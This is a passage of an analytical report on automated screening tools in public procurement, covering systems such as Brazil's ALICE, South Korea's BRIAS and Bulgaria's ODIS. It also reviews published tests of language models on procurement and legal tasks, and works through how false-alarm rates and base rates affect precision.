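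## Screening systems that public bodies use, test or propose

AssertIA helps auditors with complaints that someone has already filed. Most screening systems in public bodies work earlier, searching thousands of purchases for the few worth an auditor's time. The ones with the longest track records run on fixed rules and contain no language model, although governments and newspapers call nearly all of these systems AI.

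The systems also differ in how much authority their output has. An alert has no effect unless somebody acts on it. A suggested answer to an audit question has more influence, because an auditor can adopt it unchanged. Output has the most authority when it is itself the decision and no official has to confirm it. The table lists the systems roughly from least to most authority.

| System | What it reads | Method | Output | Who acts on it |
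|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE, Brazil | Tender notices and related documents | Keyword searches, fixed rules, database checks | Alert | Auditors and, since 2025, buyers |
| BRIAS, South Korea | Bid data | Score on a few indicators | List of suspicious tenders | Competition investigators |
| Court of Auditors, Portugal | Contract, accounts and entity registers | Rules, inference and machine learning | Risk signals | Auditors |
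| PREVENT 2.0, Romania | Procurement procedures and the people involved | Automated search for links | Conflict-of-interest alert | Integrity inspectors |
| Company Analysis Tool, UK | Company register, contract notices, Wikipedia, news | Language model | Ranking of companies | Procurement staff, if a public body adopts it |
| Public Contracting Observatory, Chile | Procurement data | Language models and other tools | Possible irregularities | The observatory |
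| National auditor's platform, India (in development) | Audit records | Language model | Risk areas, draft audit plans | Auditors |
| ODIS, Bulgaria (from 2027) | Tender documents and contracts | Language model | Suggested answers with references | Auditors |
| Points-based tenders, Kazakhstan | Bidders' data | Points system | The winner | Nobody has to |

### ALICE and its alerts

ALICE has the longest published record of results. Its name is a Portuguese acronym for "analyser of tenders, contracts and notices". The Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), the Brazilian federal government's internal auditor, created it in 2014. The CGU later shared it with the audit court TCU, which develops its own version.

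Every day ALICE downloads new documents from the main purchasing portals. According to Dantas and Martins in *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, it mostly searches new tender notices for keywords, for example to find buyers demanding a certificate they can't legally require. After an electronic auction, it compares the resulting data with other government databases, including one of barred suppliers. According to *Robot Alice*, an entry that CGU supplied to OECD OPSI's collection of public-sector innovations, the program checks for about 40 types of risk and sends alerts to more than 500 people.

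Auditors then decide whether an alert deserves a closer look. Because most of the tenders are still open, auditors can get a faulty tender corrected or cancelled before the buyer signs a contract. The focus on open tenders also limits what ALICE can do about transparency breaches after the award, and the program cannot check documents that a buyer never publishes.

CGU's *Relatório de Gestão* (2025) reports that in 2024 ALICE analysed over 118,000 purchases and led to 214 audits of purchases worth R$26.17 billion, with R$1.25 billion (roughly $240 million) in financial benefits. Press reports give slightly fewer audits (212 in Clic Portela and 206 in Jornal Panorama Minas), probably because CGU updated its count.

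Only 19,904 of the 2024 purchases came from bodies that CGU audits. For the other 98,165, it can at most pass on the alert. ALICE's 2023 ratio of one audit for about 940 purchases therefore understates CGU's activity. If all 214 audits in 2024 concerned bodies under its supervision, CGU audited about one in 93 of their purchases.

CGU's *Relatório de Gestão* (2026) also reports that about 10% of purchases raised an alert in 2025, including 8,790 by bodies that CGU audits, and that ALICE supported 317 preventive audits. On the same assumption as before, that is about one audit for every 28 alerts. Auditors may have dropped the rest because the alerts were wrong, the problems were minor or nobody had time, and an assessment of ALICE would depend heavily on which reason applied.

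Some of the 2025 figures are unreliable. CGU puts the total number of purchases at 193,435, but the two groups it lists add up to 284,279, and its percentages match the larger number. It also gives the financial benefits as R$2.98 billion in the minister's foreword and R$2.98 million in the chapter on audits. The billion figure is more in line with 2024, but neither figure is reliable enough to quote without checking.

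### How much ALICE saves

CGU estimates all these benefits itself and counts one when public managers adopt its auditors' recommendations. In one case, after an ALICE alert, auditors examined the budget for a road project, and the buyer cut its reference price by about R$100 million. A reference price is the buyer's estimate of what the work should cost, so if companies would have bid well below the original price anyway, the state saved less than R$100 million. The auditors also did most of the work in this case, and they might have chosen to examine such a large project without an alert.

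According to OECD OPSI, ALICE's alerts led to the suspension or cancellation of tenders worth more than R$9.7 billion between 2019 and 2022, while CGU counted R$1.3 billion as financial benefits over the same period. A gap is to be expected because a buyer may correct a suspended tender and go ahead with it. For 2024, Jornal Panorama Minas reports savings of only R$257.25 million, which appears to be an earlier count limited to completed audits.

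SAI Brazil's *ALICE 360 V2.0 AI in Procurement Oversight* (2025), a presentation on a newer version of the tool at the audit court, mentions potential savings of R$5.36 billion a year. This figure is hypothetical, based on the assumptions that R$107.25 billion of procurement is at risk and that 5% of that amount is overpricing.

An independent estimate of savings would compare tenders that auditors examined because of an alert with similar tenders for which they received no alert. None of the published savings figures come from such a comparison.

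Dantas and Martins examined 17 alerts from 2021 about three state-owned technology and telecommunications companies and classed 76.4% as unfounded. The unfounded alerts included some about tenders for lift maintenance and LED lamps, while an alert about a laptop purchase was justified. Both are CGU auditors, so their study isn't independent either, though its main result is unflattering to their employer.

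That leaves four good alerts out of 17, a precision of 24%. The sample is too small to say much about ALICE as a whole. In a random sample of 17, this result would be compatible with a true precision of anywhere from about 10% to 47%, but Dantas and Martins chose the three companies because the data were easy to get, and one tender appears twice in their list. They still considered the tool worthwhile because the recorded benefits exceeded the cost of the auditors' time.

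CGU has since connected ALICE to the federal purchasing system so that buyers can check their own documents during a tender. Buyers can then fix mistakes early, but a dishonest buyer could also use the check to learn which wording avoids an alert.

### Collusion, overpricing and conflicts of interest

South Korea's Bid Rigging Indicator Analysis System (BRIAS) screens tenders for signs of collusion between bidders, which is a different offence from a buyer's failure to publish. The Korea Fair Trade Commission, the national competition authority, has run it since 2006. BRIAS collects tender data from 1,042 authorities, according to Korea's June 2026 note to the OECD. It scores tenders on factors such as the successful bid rate (usually the winning price as a share of the buyer's estimate), the number of bidders and any restrictions on who could bid. Investigators look further into tenders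 that score above a threshold.

*AI in public procurement*, an overview by the Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes open procurement data, says BRIAS uses sophisticated AI models. A KFTC presentation calls it a "database-like system", which fits Korea's description much better. An upgrade scheduled for 2026 would add data on each round of bidding, links between companies, and a search method that groups similar goods even when buyers classify them differently. These are more advanced statistics, but Korea doesn't mention a language model.

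The KFTC identified ten bid-rigging cases from BRIAS analyses over eight years. In one, concerning manhole covers for the state power company, it fined five firms a total of 2.1 billion won. Open Contracting Partnership reports that fines over seven years came to nearly 40 times the system's maintenance costs. This comparison is flattering because it excludes the cost of the investigations needed to prove collusion after BRIAS has produced a score. Assessing the scores' accuracy would require knowing how many high-scoring tenders investigators examined and cleared.

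Brazil's competition authority has a similar system, Cérebro, which also compares the wording of bids and hidden data in the files. According to Dantas and Martins, Cérebro led to a 2018 operation that found evidence of collusion in 50 tenders and signs of coordination in more than 4,700.

According to Open Contracting Partnership, the risk framework of Portugal's Court of Auditors combines data from the public contracts portal with records of accounts and public entities to look for unpublished tenders, overpriced contracts and companies taking turns to win. Some of its checks are fixed rules and others use machine learning, in which a program derives patterns from past data. Open Contracting Partnership does not report how many breaches the framework has found.

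Paraguay's procurement agency has a statistical model trained on past procedures that suppliers successfully challenged. It may be weakest on direct awards and single-bidder tenders, because these rarely draw complaints and so provide few training examples.

Romania's National Integrity Agency runs PREVENT 2.0, which checks procurement procedures for conflicts of interest before the buyer spends any money. The agency announced four cases from a single month. Antena 3 reported that AI had found them, but the agency refers only to algorithms. The cases involve family ties, shareholdings and company posts, which a program could find without a language model by matching people across registers.

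In the clearest case, a company owned by the husband of an evaluation committee member had bid for seven lots. The agency notified the procurement regulator, and the buyer replaced the committee member. In another case, PREVENT 2.0 detected a possible link between an official and a subcontractor. Inspectors then found that the official's company and the subcontractor had jointly founded a third company, since struck off the register.

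The agency put the combined value of the four procedures at more than 115 million lei, but the individual amounts it gave add up to about 142 million. Both totals refer to the value of the purchases, not to any loss the alerts prevented.

Azerbaijan is adding automated analysis of suspicious cases to its procurement portal, according to Report's *В Азербайджане усиливается контроль за госзакупками с помощью ИИ* (2026). The deputy head of the competition agency announced this in December 2026 but gave no results. His description would fit either a system of fixed rules or a language model.

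### Tools that use language models

The UK's Company Analysis Tool uses a language model. The consultancy Butterfly Data developed it with Oxford Insights, which advises governments on technology. Business News Wales reports that the tool combines data from the company register and the government's contracts website with Wikipedia and news articles, and ranks companies by risk. The warning signs include late or undisclosed contract awards, procedures with limited competition, newly registered companies and negative press coverage.

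A language model is useful here for reading news articles, which don't have fixed fields. The tool ranks suppliers, but buyers are responsible for publishing awards on time, so a company could look riskier because a council it supplied published an award late. Ranking buyers or individual awards would make more sense for finding transparency breaches. The developers have suggested uses for several government departments and invited public bodies to help test the tool, so it is best regarded as a prototype.

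Chile's procurement agency, ChileCompra, runs a Public Contracting Observatory that uses language models and other tools to look for irregularities in procurement data, according to Open Contracting Partnership. The agency also uses AI to extract information from PDF documents for monitoring. Open Contracting Partnership doesn't report how many irregularities the observatory has confirmed or how often the tools are wrong.

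India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is still developing its language-model platform. The auditor's head, K Sanjay Murthy, describes the plans in ABP Live's *CAG Develops AI Tool To Spot Fraud, Cartels In Government Contracts*. The auditor's offices produce 20,000 to 25,000 inspection reports a year, and the language model would help staff identify risk areas, design audits and share knowledge. To analyse procurement, the auditor would instead use anomaly detection, risk scores and maps of links between companies. Murthy also hopes for indicators of cartel risk in near real time, but calls this a vision. He doesn't say that a language model is already finding fraud in contracts, though the headline can give that impression.

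### ODIS, Bulgaria's audit assistant

Of the language-model tools covered here, ODIS comes closest to giving a verdict, because its first module checks whether purchases complied with procurement law. Bulgaria's National Audit Office developed ODIS with INSAIT, a computer science institute at Sofia University, and plans to use it in its 2027 audits. It runs on BgGPT, a language model for Bulgarian.

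ODIS automatically collects a purchase's public documents from the national procurement platform, including the requirements, the contracts and information about the bidders. According to 24 Chasa, it then suggests answers to audit questions, with reasons and references. For example, if asked whether the buyer had justified a direct award, it might cite the buyer's explanation and the condition that the explanation failed to address. The auditor reviews the answer and can add documents that aren't public. The audit office keeps its working papers and conclusions in an isolated environment with no internet access.

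An auditor who reads the suggested answer before the buyer's internal report may be inclined to see a breach, even if that report justifies the award.

The inconsistencies ODIS detects are formally only potential ones, and the auditor alone decides whether they are violations. ODIS therefore has no more legal authority than ALICE, but in practice its output could have more influence because it drafts the analysis that an ALICE alert leaves to the auditor.

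The audit office expects ODIS to halve the time needed for each check, which Fakti.bg says now takes between two days and more than a week. Dimitar Glavchev, the office's president, made this forecast before auditors had begun their training. The office also says that ODIS passed tests in a real working environment, but neither outlet reports accuracy figures from them. Halving the time would be a much larger gain than the roughly 20% that Brazil's audit court has reported for most tasks with AssertIA. But it would be of little use if auditors saved the time by skipping the references, so the office would need to measure errors as well as hours.

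### A Greek proposal for continuous auditing

Greek law requires public bodies to publish their administrative decisions, including procurement decisions, on the Diavgeia platform, which holds more than 71 million of them. In *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight*, Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) extracted the text of about a million of these decisions and proposed two systems that could monitor such data, but they have not built either.

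The AI Public Decision Auditor would examine decisions as public bodies publish them, using statistics and language models. It would look for:

- spending that departs from a body's usual pattern, or that has an inconsistent justification;
- decisions that contradict earlier ones;
- missing signatures, unusual chains of approval and rushed publication;
- clusters of decisions around elections or budget deadlines.

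The auditor's warnings would go to citizens and journalists as well as official watchdogs. Its obvious weakness is that it could flag lawful decisions because they are unusual and miss breaches that are routine. If a ministry always sends its award notices two months late, a program that compares the ministry only with its own past will not flag the delay. To catch such breaches, the auditor would also need explicit rules, such as the 30-day limit.

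The other proposal is a simulated panel of four agents. One would check a decision against existing law, another would estimate its effect on the budget, a third would examine the procedure and a fourth would consider its fairness to different groups. They would challenge one another and produce a report showing where they agreed and disagreed, instead of a single score. This could help with a justification for a direct award, where a reader needs the arguments on both sides. But agents that run on the same underlying model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among four human experts.

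The agent responsible for procedure would also alter details such as dates and signatures to see how small a change would make a decision irregular. Antoniou and colleagues call this the decision's "fragility". A notice sent on the 29th day would comply with the law but be fragile, since two more days would make it late. The panel would have to separate fragility from actual breaches in its report, because readers could easily confuse them.

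Antoniou and colleagues built a chatbot that answers questions about published decisions. It searches the collection by keyword and gives the eight best matches to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now old. The chatbot answered 66.6% of 500 questions correctly, according to an automated comparison with reference answers. In a separate manual test of 20 questions that required combining several decisions, 14 answers were fully correct, three partly correct and three wrong.

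Antoniou and colleagues report the manual result as 85% accuracy and say that partly correct answers count for half. By that formula, the score should be 77.5%, because the 85% figure gives partly correct answers full marks. The chatbot scored lowest, at 60%, on questions that required adding up amounts. An auditor would need correct totals to detect a split purchase. Answering questions about documents is also much easier than deciding whether a public body broke the law.

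### When the output is binding

The news outlet BAQ.KZ reports that tenders in Kazakhstan will go through a system that uses ratings and points to choose the winner automatically, with no tender commission and no way for bidders to complain about the result.

BAQ.KZ links this to the introduction of "elements of artificial intelligence", but a points system can work without a language model, by applying fixed weights to each bidder's price, experience and other data and selecting the highest total. The finance minister credits AI with more specific results in monitoring public payments. In one example, 66 payments in a month went out under different people's names but with the same account or personal identification number. A simple search for duplicates could also find such payments.

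Compared with a commission, a fixed formula lets everyone see the weights in advance and stops officials from quietly favouring a friend when scoring the bids. But officials still choose the criteria and can write them to suit one company. The data can also be wrong. If a register omitted a completed contract and a builder lost five points as a result, a commission could look at the contract and correct the score. Under the system that BAQ.KZ describes, the builder would lose the tender and could not challenge the result.

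Kazakhstan's system decides who receives a contract, which is a different task from screening. ALICE and ODIS help people judge how a public body made its purchase. A country could automate its awards and still need auditors to check whether buyers published them properly and used fair criteria.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, as a minister and said that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders. It is hard to tell from the title how much Diella decides. If a committee scores the bids and an official signs the award, Diella is an assistant like the others, and it has binding authority only if its choice takes effect without them.

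## What tests have measured

Public bodies have published few accuracy figures for their screening systems, so most of the evidence on language models comes from researchers' tests. These tests cover tasks similar to award screening: checking tender notices, deciding procurement complaints, reviewing a bid and reviewing commercial contracts. Nobody appears to have published a test of a language model on a large set of real award notices or direct awards for which auditors had determined the right answers. *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026), a paper on procurement in Ecuador, says that modern language models are rarely used to detect corruption.

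The INACIA and OptiGov results from earlier sections don't fill the gap. INACIA's scores measure how much two texts overlap, and code could have checked all twelve rules in OptiGov's test without a language model.

### Fifty Brazilian tender notices

Araujo, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested models on the notices that buyers publish before an award. They used 50 official tender notices and 736 "audit instances". An instance is presumably one question about one notice, which would make about 15 questions per notice. They compared three ways of giving a model the text:

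- the whole notice at once, using a model with a long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at one time);
- a ready-made file search that comes with the model;
- a retrieval pipeline that the researchers built themselves.

No method was best at everything. Models with long context windows were better at confirming that a notice explicitly met a requirement, while models using retrieval were more sensitive to possible breaches caused by omissions. Performance also varied widely with the kind of question, especially when it called for interpretation or depended on something missing from the documents.

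The difference between the methods is plausibly due to how much text the model receives. A model with the whole text certainly has the required clause if the notice contains it. If the clause is missing, though, the model may mistake another clause for it among a hundred pages of similar wording. A model that receives only five passages, none of which contains the clause, is more likely to report that it is missing.

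A model that relies on search will also conclude that a clause is missing if the clause is, say, on page 80 and the search failed to find it. The method that catches more omissions may therefore also raise more false alarms, and the two methods can't be ranked without a false-alarm rate for each. In their abstract, Araujo and colleagues give no scores and don't name the models or explain who supplied the reference answers. Their results indicate which method suits which question, but not how large the difference is or whether newer models would show the same pattern.

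Retrieval could first flag clauses that seem to be missing, and a model could then search the whole document for each one. This would help less with award notices, because they are short and the decisive evidence is often in other documents.

### An exam for procurement judges

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, the country's procurement review body, take an exam with 50 multiple-choice questions on procurement and civil law, a two-hour exercise in writing a judgment, and an interview. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, on the first two parts of the 2025 exam. The government office that supports the Chamber requested the research to find out which of the Chamber's tasks a language model could help with.

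The researchers didn't know the questions in advance, kept to the candidates' time limits and submitted the models' first answers without corrections. The official jury marked them.

To prepare for the knowledge test, Karp and colleagues tried several methods on about 250 questions from earlier exams. The best was an elaborate pipeline that searched judgments, summaries of rulings and a commentary on procurement law. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 77.9% without documents to 88.4%, so they chose it for the real exam. On that exam, GPT-4.1 scored only 74% and Bielik 70%. Limits on how often the program could call the model left Claude time for only 30 of the 50 questions, and it got 20 right, for a score of 40%.

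The researchers then gave the models the same questions with a simpler search, which supplied ten provisions of law. GPT-4.1 scored 84%, Bielik 78% and Claude 54%. The search had used the answer options as well as the question, which a lawyer with no list of possible answers could not do. When the search used only the question, GPT-4.1 scored 78%, Bielik 72% and Claude 62%.

The ten-point gap between GPT-4.1's results under the two methods is a difference of five answers out of 50, so it is weak evidence that the simpler search is better. The drop from 88.4% to 74% is more informative. Karp and colleagues had chosen the pipeline because it did well on the old questions, and a method chosen for that reason will usually do worse on new ones. The examiners also told them that the difficulty of the questions had changed, which could account for part of the drop. The jury had expected more than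 90%, and thought that a person who could consult the statutes would answer every question correctly.

### The written judgments

A candidate passes the written part by scoring at least 50 points out of 100 and making no fundamental errors. Karp and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, mark the same three judgments, giving it the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Use of legal provisions, jury's marks (out of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o's marks (out of 30) | Total, jury's marks | Total, GPT-4o's marks |
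|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

All three models failed, and their errors would have disqualified them regardless of their total scores. Claude cited nonexistent articles and misapplied some real ones. GPT-4.1 quoted past rulings that had little to do with the case and treated a problem that wasn't in the facts as the main legal issue. Bielik mostly repeated provisions from the exam paper and dated its judgment earlier than the appeal it was deciding.

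Claude's decision on the outcome was largely correct, but most of the exam's marks are for the reasons. A screening system could likewise flag the right award but cite the wrong law, and an auditor who checked the citation might then drop a valid flag. Code that looks up every citation would catch an article that doesn't exist, but not a real article that is irrelevant to the award.

Karp and colleagues report two jury complaints that contradict each other. The jury marked Claude down for using a one-member panel where the case needed three members, and GPT-4.1 for using several members where the case needed one. Both models were deciding the same case, so one complaint must be wrong, or the researchers recorded it wrongly.

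GPT-4o gave all three models almost full marks for the part of the work where the jury gave them zero. It also ranked Claude first and scored the best judgment five points above the worst, compared with a 29-point gap in the jury's scores. This may be partly because the better judgments looked convincing. According to Karp and colleagues, even the jury at first took the models' text for competent legal writing and noticed the faults only on close reading.

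Three judgments on one case are too few to estimate how often a model marks wrongly, but they show that a model can mark very badly even when given the correct analysis. This is a reason to be more sceptical of evaluations such as INACIA's, where GPT-4 did the marking. A newer model might be stricter, but somebody would have to compare its marks with those of human experts before relying on them.

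Karp and colleagues cite research on the Brazilian bar exam that shows the same pattern of good recall and poor application as in Poland. Models passed the multiple-choice stage but wrote petitions that legal specialists judged incomplete, incoherent or procedurally deficient.

All three models tested on the Polish exam date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released much stronger models, but no one has published their marks on this exam. The zeros for legal provisions are therefore solid evidence about the three tested models, but a weak guide to how current models would score.

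### Dates and fees in Polish appeals

The same researchers got much better results on narrower questions. Before the Chamber considers an appeal, it checks that the supplier filed on time, paid the right fee and sent a copy to the buyer. Karp and colleagues had models extract the facts for these checks from 101 past cases and used ordinary code to calculate the deadline. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on questions with two possible answers and 98.1% on dates, fees and other values.

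These averages overstate how well the systems find breaches. Only about 4% of the appeals were late, so a program that labeled every appeal as on time would have been right in 96% of cases while finding none of the late ones. GPT-4.1 extracted the correct starting date for the deadline in 97% of cases, which leaves three wrong dates per 100 appeals, of which about four were late. If each wrong date changed the result, the system would make almost as many mistakes as there were breaches to find.

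The program also assumed that a supplier had met any requirement the facts didn't mention, whereas INACIA's agent treated missing evidence as a failure. Karp and colleagues' assumption makes sense in an exam, where the examiners usually state the relevant facts clearly and leave out the rest. In award screening it would hide omissions, which are much of what a checker looks for.

### One American proposal

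*Agentic AI just proved it can fix federal procurement*, published in Nextgov in May 2026, describes a test that the ATARC Agentic AI Lab ran on three agents. KJ Lian of Amazon Web Services and Anil Chaudhry of the US Department of Transportation, who wrote the article, co-chair the lab. The agents reviewed a vendor's $8.5 million proposal to modernise a fictitious agency's data systems. One agent checked the proposal against the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main US procurement rulebook. Another checked it against presidential executive orders, and the third assessed its technical content.

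The agents reported gaps in the paperwork on subcontracting to small businesses, the details of the security framework and the justification of costs. They also noted strengths, such as the proposal's fit with the executive orders on AI. People made all the final decisions.

The test used one proposal with no published answer key, although Lian and Chaudhry call the result proof. They don't report how many faults the proposal contained, how many the agents missed or how many of the reported gaps were mistaken. They also don't name the model, so readers can't tell whether a newer one would do better. An experienced reviewer might expect the three reported gaps in almost any federal technology bid. No single agent reviewed the same proposal, so the test can't show that using three agents helped.

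The lab could have learned much more with little extra work. Since the agency was fictitious, the lab could have written twenty versions of the proposal, put known faults in some of them, and counted the faults the agents reported. Lian and Chaudhry say the system still needs confidence scores, so that reviewers know when to trust a result, and a way to allow for rules that differ between agencies. Otherwise, an award that complies with an agency's special rule could look like a breach.

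The test checked a vendor's bid before an award, whereas transparency screening checks what the buyer disclosed.

### Commercial contracts and invoices

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled test on contracts. It measures how well language models build agents for business tasks, so the models write the programs that do the reviewing. In the compliance task, these agents reviewed 50 commercial contracts from CUAD, a public collection annotated by legal experts. Each contract came with one of four company policies, such as avoiding risk or protecting intellectual property.

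An agent had to decide whether the contract complied, list any violations with the relevant passages and reasons, and separately list any clauses too ambiguous to decide. Matching the reference list of violations counted for 40% of the score, citing the right passages for 20%, the overall verdict for 10%, and the quality of the reasons, which another model judged, for 30%.

Srivastava and colleagues had each model build its agent three times and counted only the lowest of the three scores for each contract, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 counted as 0.2. The table shows each model's best result from the set-ups it ran in. It also includes a simpler task, in which the agents checked 60 supplier invoices against contracts and company policy.

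| Model that built the agent | Contracts | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0% | 0% |

The table favours the Opus models and GPT-5.5, which ran in four set-ups while the others ran in two. Small differences between models mean little in any case. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, Opus 4.8 scored 81% on invoices when instructed to test and improve its agent, and 13% without those instructions. But Srivastava and colleagues found that the instructions had no significant effect across the seven tasks. The large gap on invoices probably reflects one or two bad builds.

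In the researchers' own set-up, with the same instructions, agents built by Opus 5 averaged 54% on the contracts, but 27% if only the lowest score counted. For a public body that plans to build one agent, the average is a better guide to the likely result, while the lowest score shows how much depends on luck.

These percentages are scores, not the share of violations that an agent found. The overall verdict on each contract counts for only a tenth of the marks. A model graded 30% of the score, and the Polish exam gives some reason to distrust that part.

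Two people built reviewing agents for the contract task with help from Claude Code, and their agents scored 0.43 and 0.66. These scores don't measure how well lawyers review contracts themselves. Agents that Opus 4.8 built without a person averaged 0.35. On the invoices, both people's agents scored 0.99.

Some of the errors on contracts may have occurred because the builders didn't know the rules. They had to ask a simulated business user about the requirements, and across all the tasks Opus 5 obtained 65% of what it needed, while people obtained 83%. Procurement law is public, so the builder of an award checker would have less to ask about. However, a company policy is short and fairly direct about what a reviewer should look for, but whether a direct award is lawful can depend on case law and on evidence outside the contract.

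The benchmark also shows why developers' own tests can mislead. The models wrote tests for their agents as they worked, and in 86 of 132 builds the agent reached a near-perfect score on them. Half of these tests had no more than about eight examples. Opus 4.8's own tests showed an average improvement of 16.9 points per build, but the researchers' separate examples showed an improvement of 3.2 points. Similarly, the Bulgarian audit office has stated that ODIS passed its tests, but a reader can't tell whether they were demanding without knowing who wrote them, how many cases they contained and what counted as a pass.

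These models are much newer than those in the Polish exam, but developers have since released others with no published scores on the contract task.

### When experts give different answers

Tests of award screening need reference answers, which are hard to obtain even from experts. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (Muço, 2025) compares several attempts to count corruption in the reports of a Brazilian programme that chose municipalities for audit by lottery.

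Two groups of economists read reports from the programme and counted the corrupt acts in each municipality. Ferraz and Finan counted 1.9 on average. Timmons and Garfias, who tried to follow roughly the same method, counted 3.8. The samples didn't cover exactly the same municipalities (Ferraz and Finan's had 462 observations and Timmons and Garfias's had 364), which may explain some of the difference. But the two groups' counts were identical for only 34 municipalities and differed by at most one for 99, including those 34.

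Muço then built an automatic index from word lists and features such as the length of the report. It explained over 70% of the variation in the economists' counts for the municipalities on which they agreed or nearly agreed. For the full samples, it explained only 38% of the variation in Ferraz and Finan's counts and 49% in those of Timmons and Garfias. Muço attributes much of the difference between 38% and 49% to the wider scale that Timmons and Garfias used. The index contains no language model, but a language-model agent tested only on awards on which auditors agree would likewise score better than it would in daily use, when it would also have to screen disputed awards.

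Disagreement between auditors also limits what a score can mean, because the score depends on whose judgments are used. Suppose two auditors judge 100 direct awards and disagree about 20 of them. A system that matched all of one auditor's judgments would score 100% against hers and 80% against her colleague's.

Auditors and researchers can also have different purposes. In later rounds of the programme, the federal auditors at CGU marked irregularities as severe if they might cost the government a lot of money, while the economists judged severity by the nature and criminality of the act. Muço's index explained about 30% of the variation in CGU's counts. Neither definition would suit a test of transparency screening, because a missing award notice is a clear breach but may cost nothing directly and involve no crime, so both sets of labels could omit it.

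### Awards that nobody has audited

Most awards have no label because no auditor has examined them. If researchers treat unaudited awards as compliant, a system that finds a real breach among them is marked wrong. If researchers leave them out, the test covers only awards that somebody had a reason to check, which may not be typical.

Auditors carried out about one audit for every 28 ALICE alerts in 2025, so most of the alerts have not been shown to be right or wrong. The 17 alerts that Dantas and Martins examined can be used to estimate precision but not recall. Estimating recall would require auditors to examine purchases that ALICE did not flag.

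Past findings also reflect what auditors chose to look for. If an audit institution concentrates on large building contracts, a test made from its findings will contain many building contracts and few software licences. A system could do well on that test and still be useless for the hospital's maintenance contract. The Brazilian lottery removed some of this bias by choosing municipalities at random, but it left out the largest cities, and the auditors examined only federal money. As Muço points out, an index made from their reports can contain only the irregularities they documented.

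Enforcement cases are also an incomplete record of misconduct. A case is strong evidence of misconduct, but a company with no case against it may have escaped attention. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), a test on fraud in company accounts, takes its reference answers from US enforcement cases, and current models did poorly on it. *AuditFraudBench* also acknowledges that it doesn't capture how auditors ask for more evidence and revise their judgments.

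This matters particularly for direct awards. In the hospital example, an auditor with access to the files might find the award lawful despite the poor justification in the notice. A test that gives a model only the notice but scores it against the auditor's final conclusion would penalise the model for lacking information that was only in the files.

*What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) reports a check for a related fault in its own benchmark, which tests models on company-finance documents. The check looked for the quotation behind each reference answer, both in the original filing and in the passage that the models received. It confirmed that the quotation was present for 416 answers and absent for five, but the other 49 couldn't be checked. The models' answers were much less stable on the items that the check flagged, with an instability score of 0.255 against 0.087 for the rest.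 Without such a check, a researcher might blame the model for an unstable answer when the passage it received lacked the evidence.

### Making an answer key

Late award notices seem to be an exception, because code can identify them from two dates, provided the dates are right. Muñoz Plá warns that publication delays can place Spanish contracts outside the year of their award, and that some institutions' records are less complete than others'. An answer key made from the same public data as the test would repeat any mistakes in that data, so somebody would need to check at least a sample against signed contracts.

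Another solution is to use documents with known errors. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese financial documents, pairs faulty text with a corrected version. In one example, the faulty text gives a drinking-water project a planned duration of 180 hours instead of 180 calendar days. In another, the words "except in special circumstances" weaken a ban on imposing unreasonable conditions on the winning bidder. Some of the faulty texts also omit information, such as the criteria bidders must meet.

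With known errors, a researcher can calculate both precision and recall, at least for those errors. But known errors are often simpler than real breaches. When a buyer wants to avoid competition, the documents are probably all consistent, and the weak point is a claim about the market that only someone outside the buyer's office could disprove. Such a buyer doesn't usually insert an odd phrase into an otherwise correct document.

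The remaining option is to have specialists judge a random sample of awards with access to the full files, which is expensive. According to ECM Connection's *Latvian Scientists Create A Tool For More Efficient Public Procurement Evaluation* (2026), Latvia's Central Finance and Contracting Agency asked researchers whether AI could reduce the work of evaluating purchases, which often takes two specialists several days per purchase. If the pair took three days per award, a sample of 200 would take them 600 working days, or well over two years. At a base rate of 5%, they would find about ten breaches, and a system that caught eight of them could have a true recall anywhere from roughly 50% to 95%.

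## False alarms and missed breaches at scale

With a good answer key, a developer can measure a system's recall and false-alarm rate on a few hundred awards. An audit office that plans to run the system on every award also needs the base rate of breaches, because the share of flags that are correct depends on all three.

### From recall to precision

Let *p* be the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false-alarm rate. A share *p* of all awards are in breach and the system flags *R* of those, so correct flags make up *pR* of all awards. The compliant share is 1 − *p* and the system flags *F* of it, so false alarms make up (1 − *p*)*F*. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

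precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose a hypothetical system with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate screens 100,000 awards a year. If 5% of the awards are in breach, it flags 4,000 of the 5,000 breaches and 4,750 of the 95,000 compliant awards. Its precision is 4,000 out of 8,750 flagged awards, or about 46%. The table also covers two other base rates.

| Base rate | Breaches flagged | Compliant awards flagged | Precision |
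|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |

The system is the same in every row. At a base rate of 1%, about six in seven flags are wrong because so many compliant awards can trigger false alarms. As with the late Polish appeals, overall accuracy hides this. The system would classify about 95% of the awards in the bottom row correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would classify about 99% correctly.

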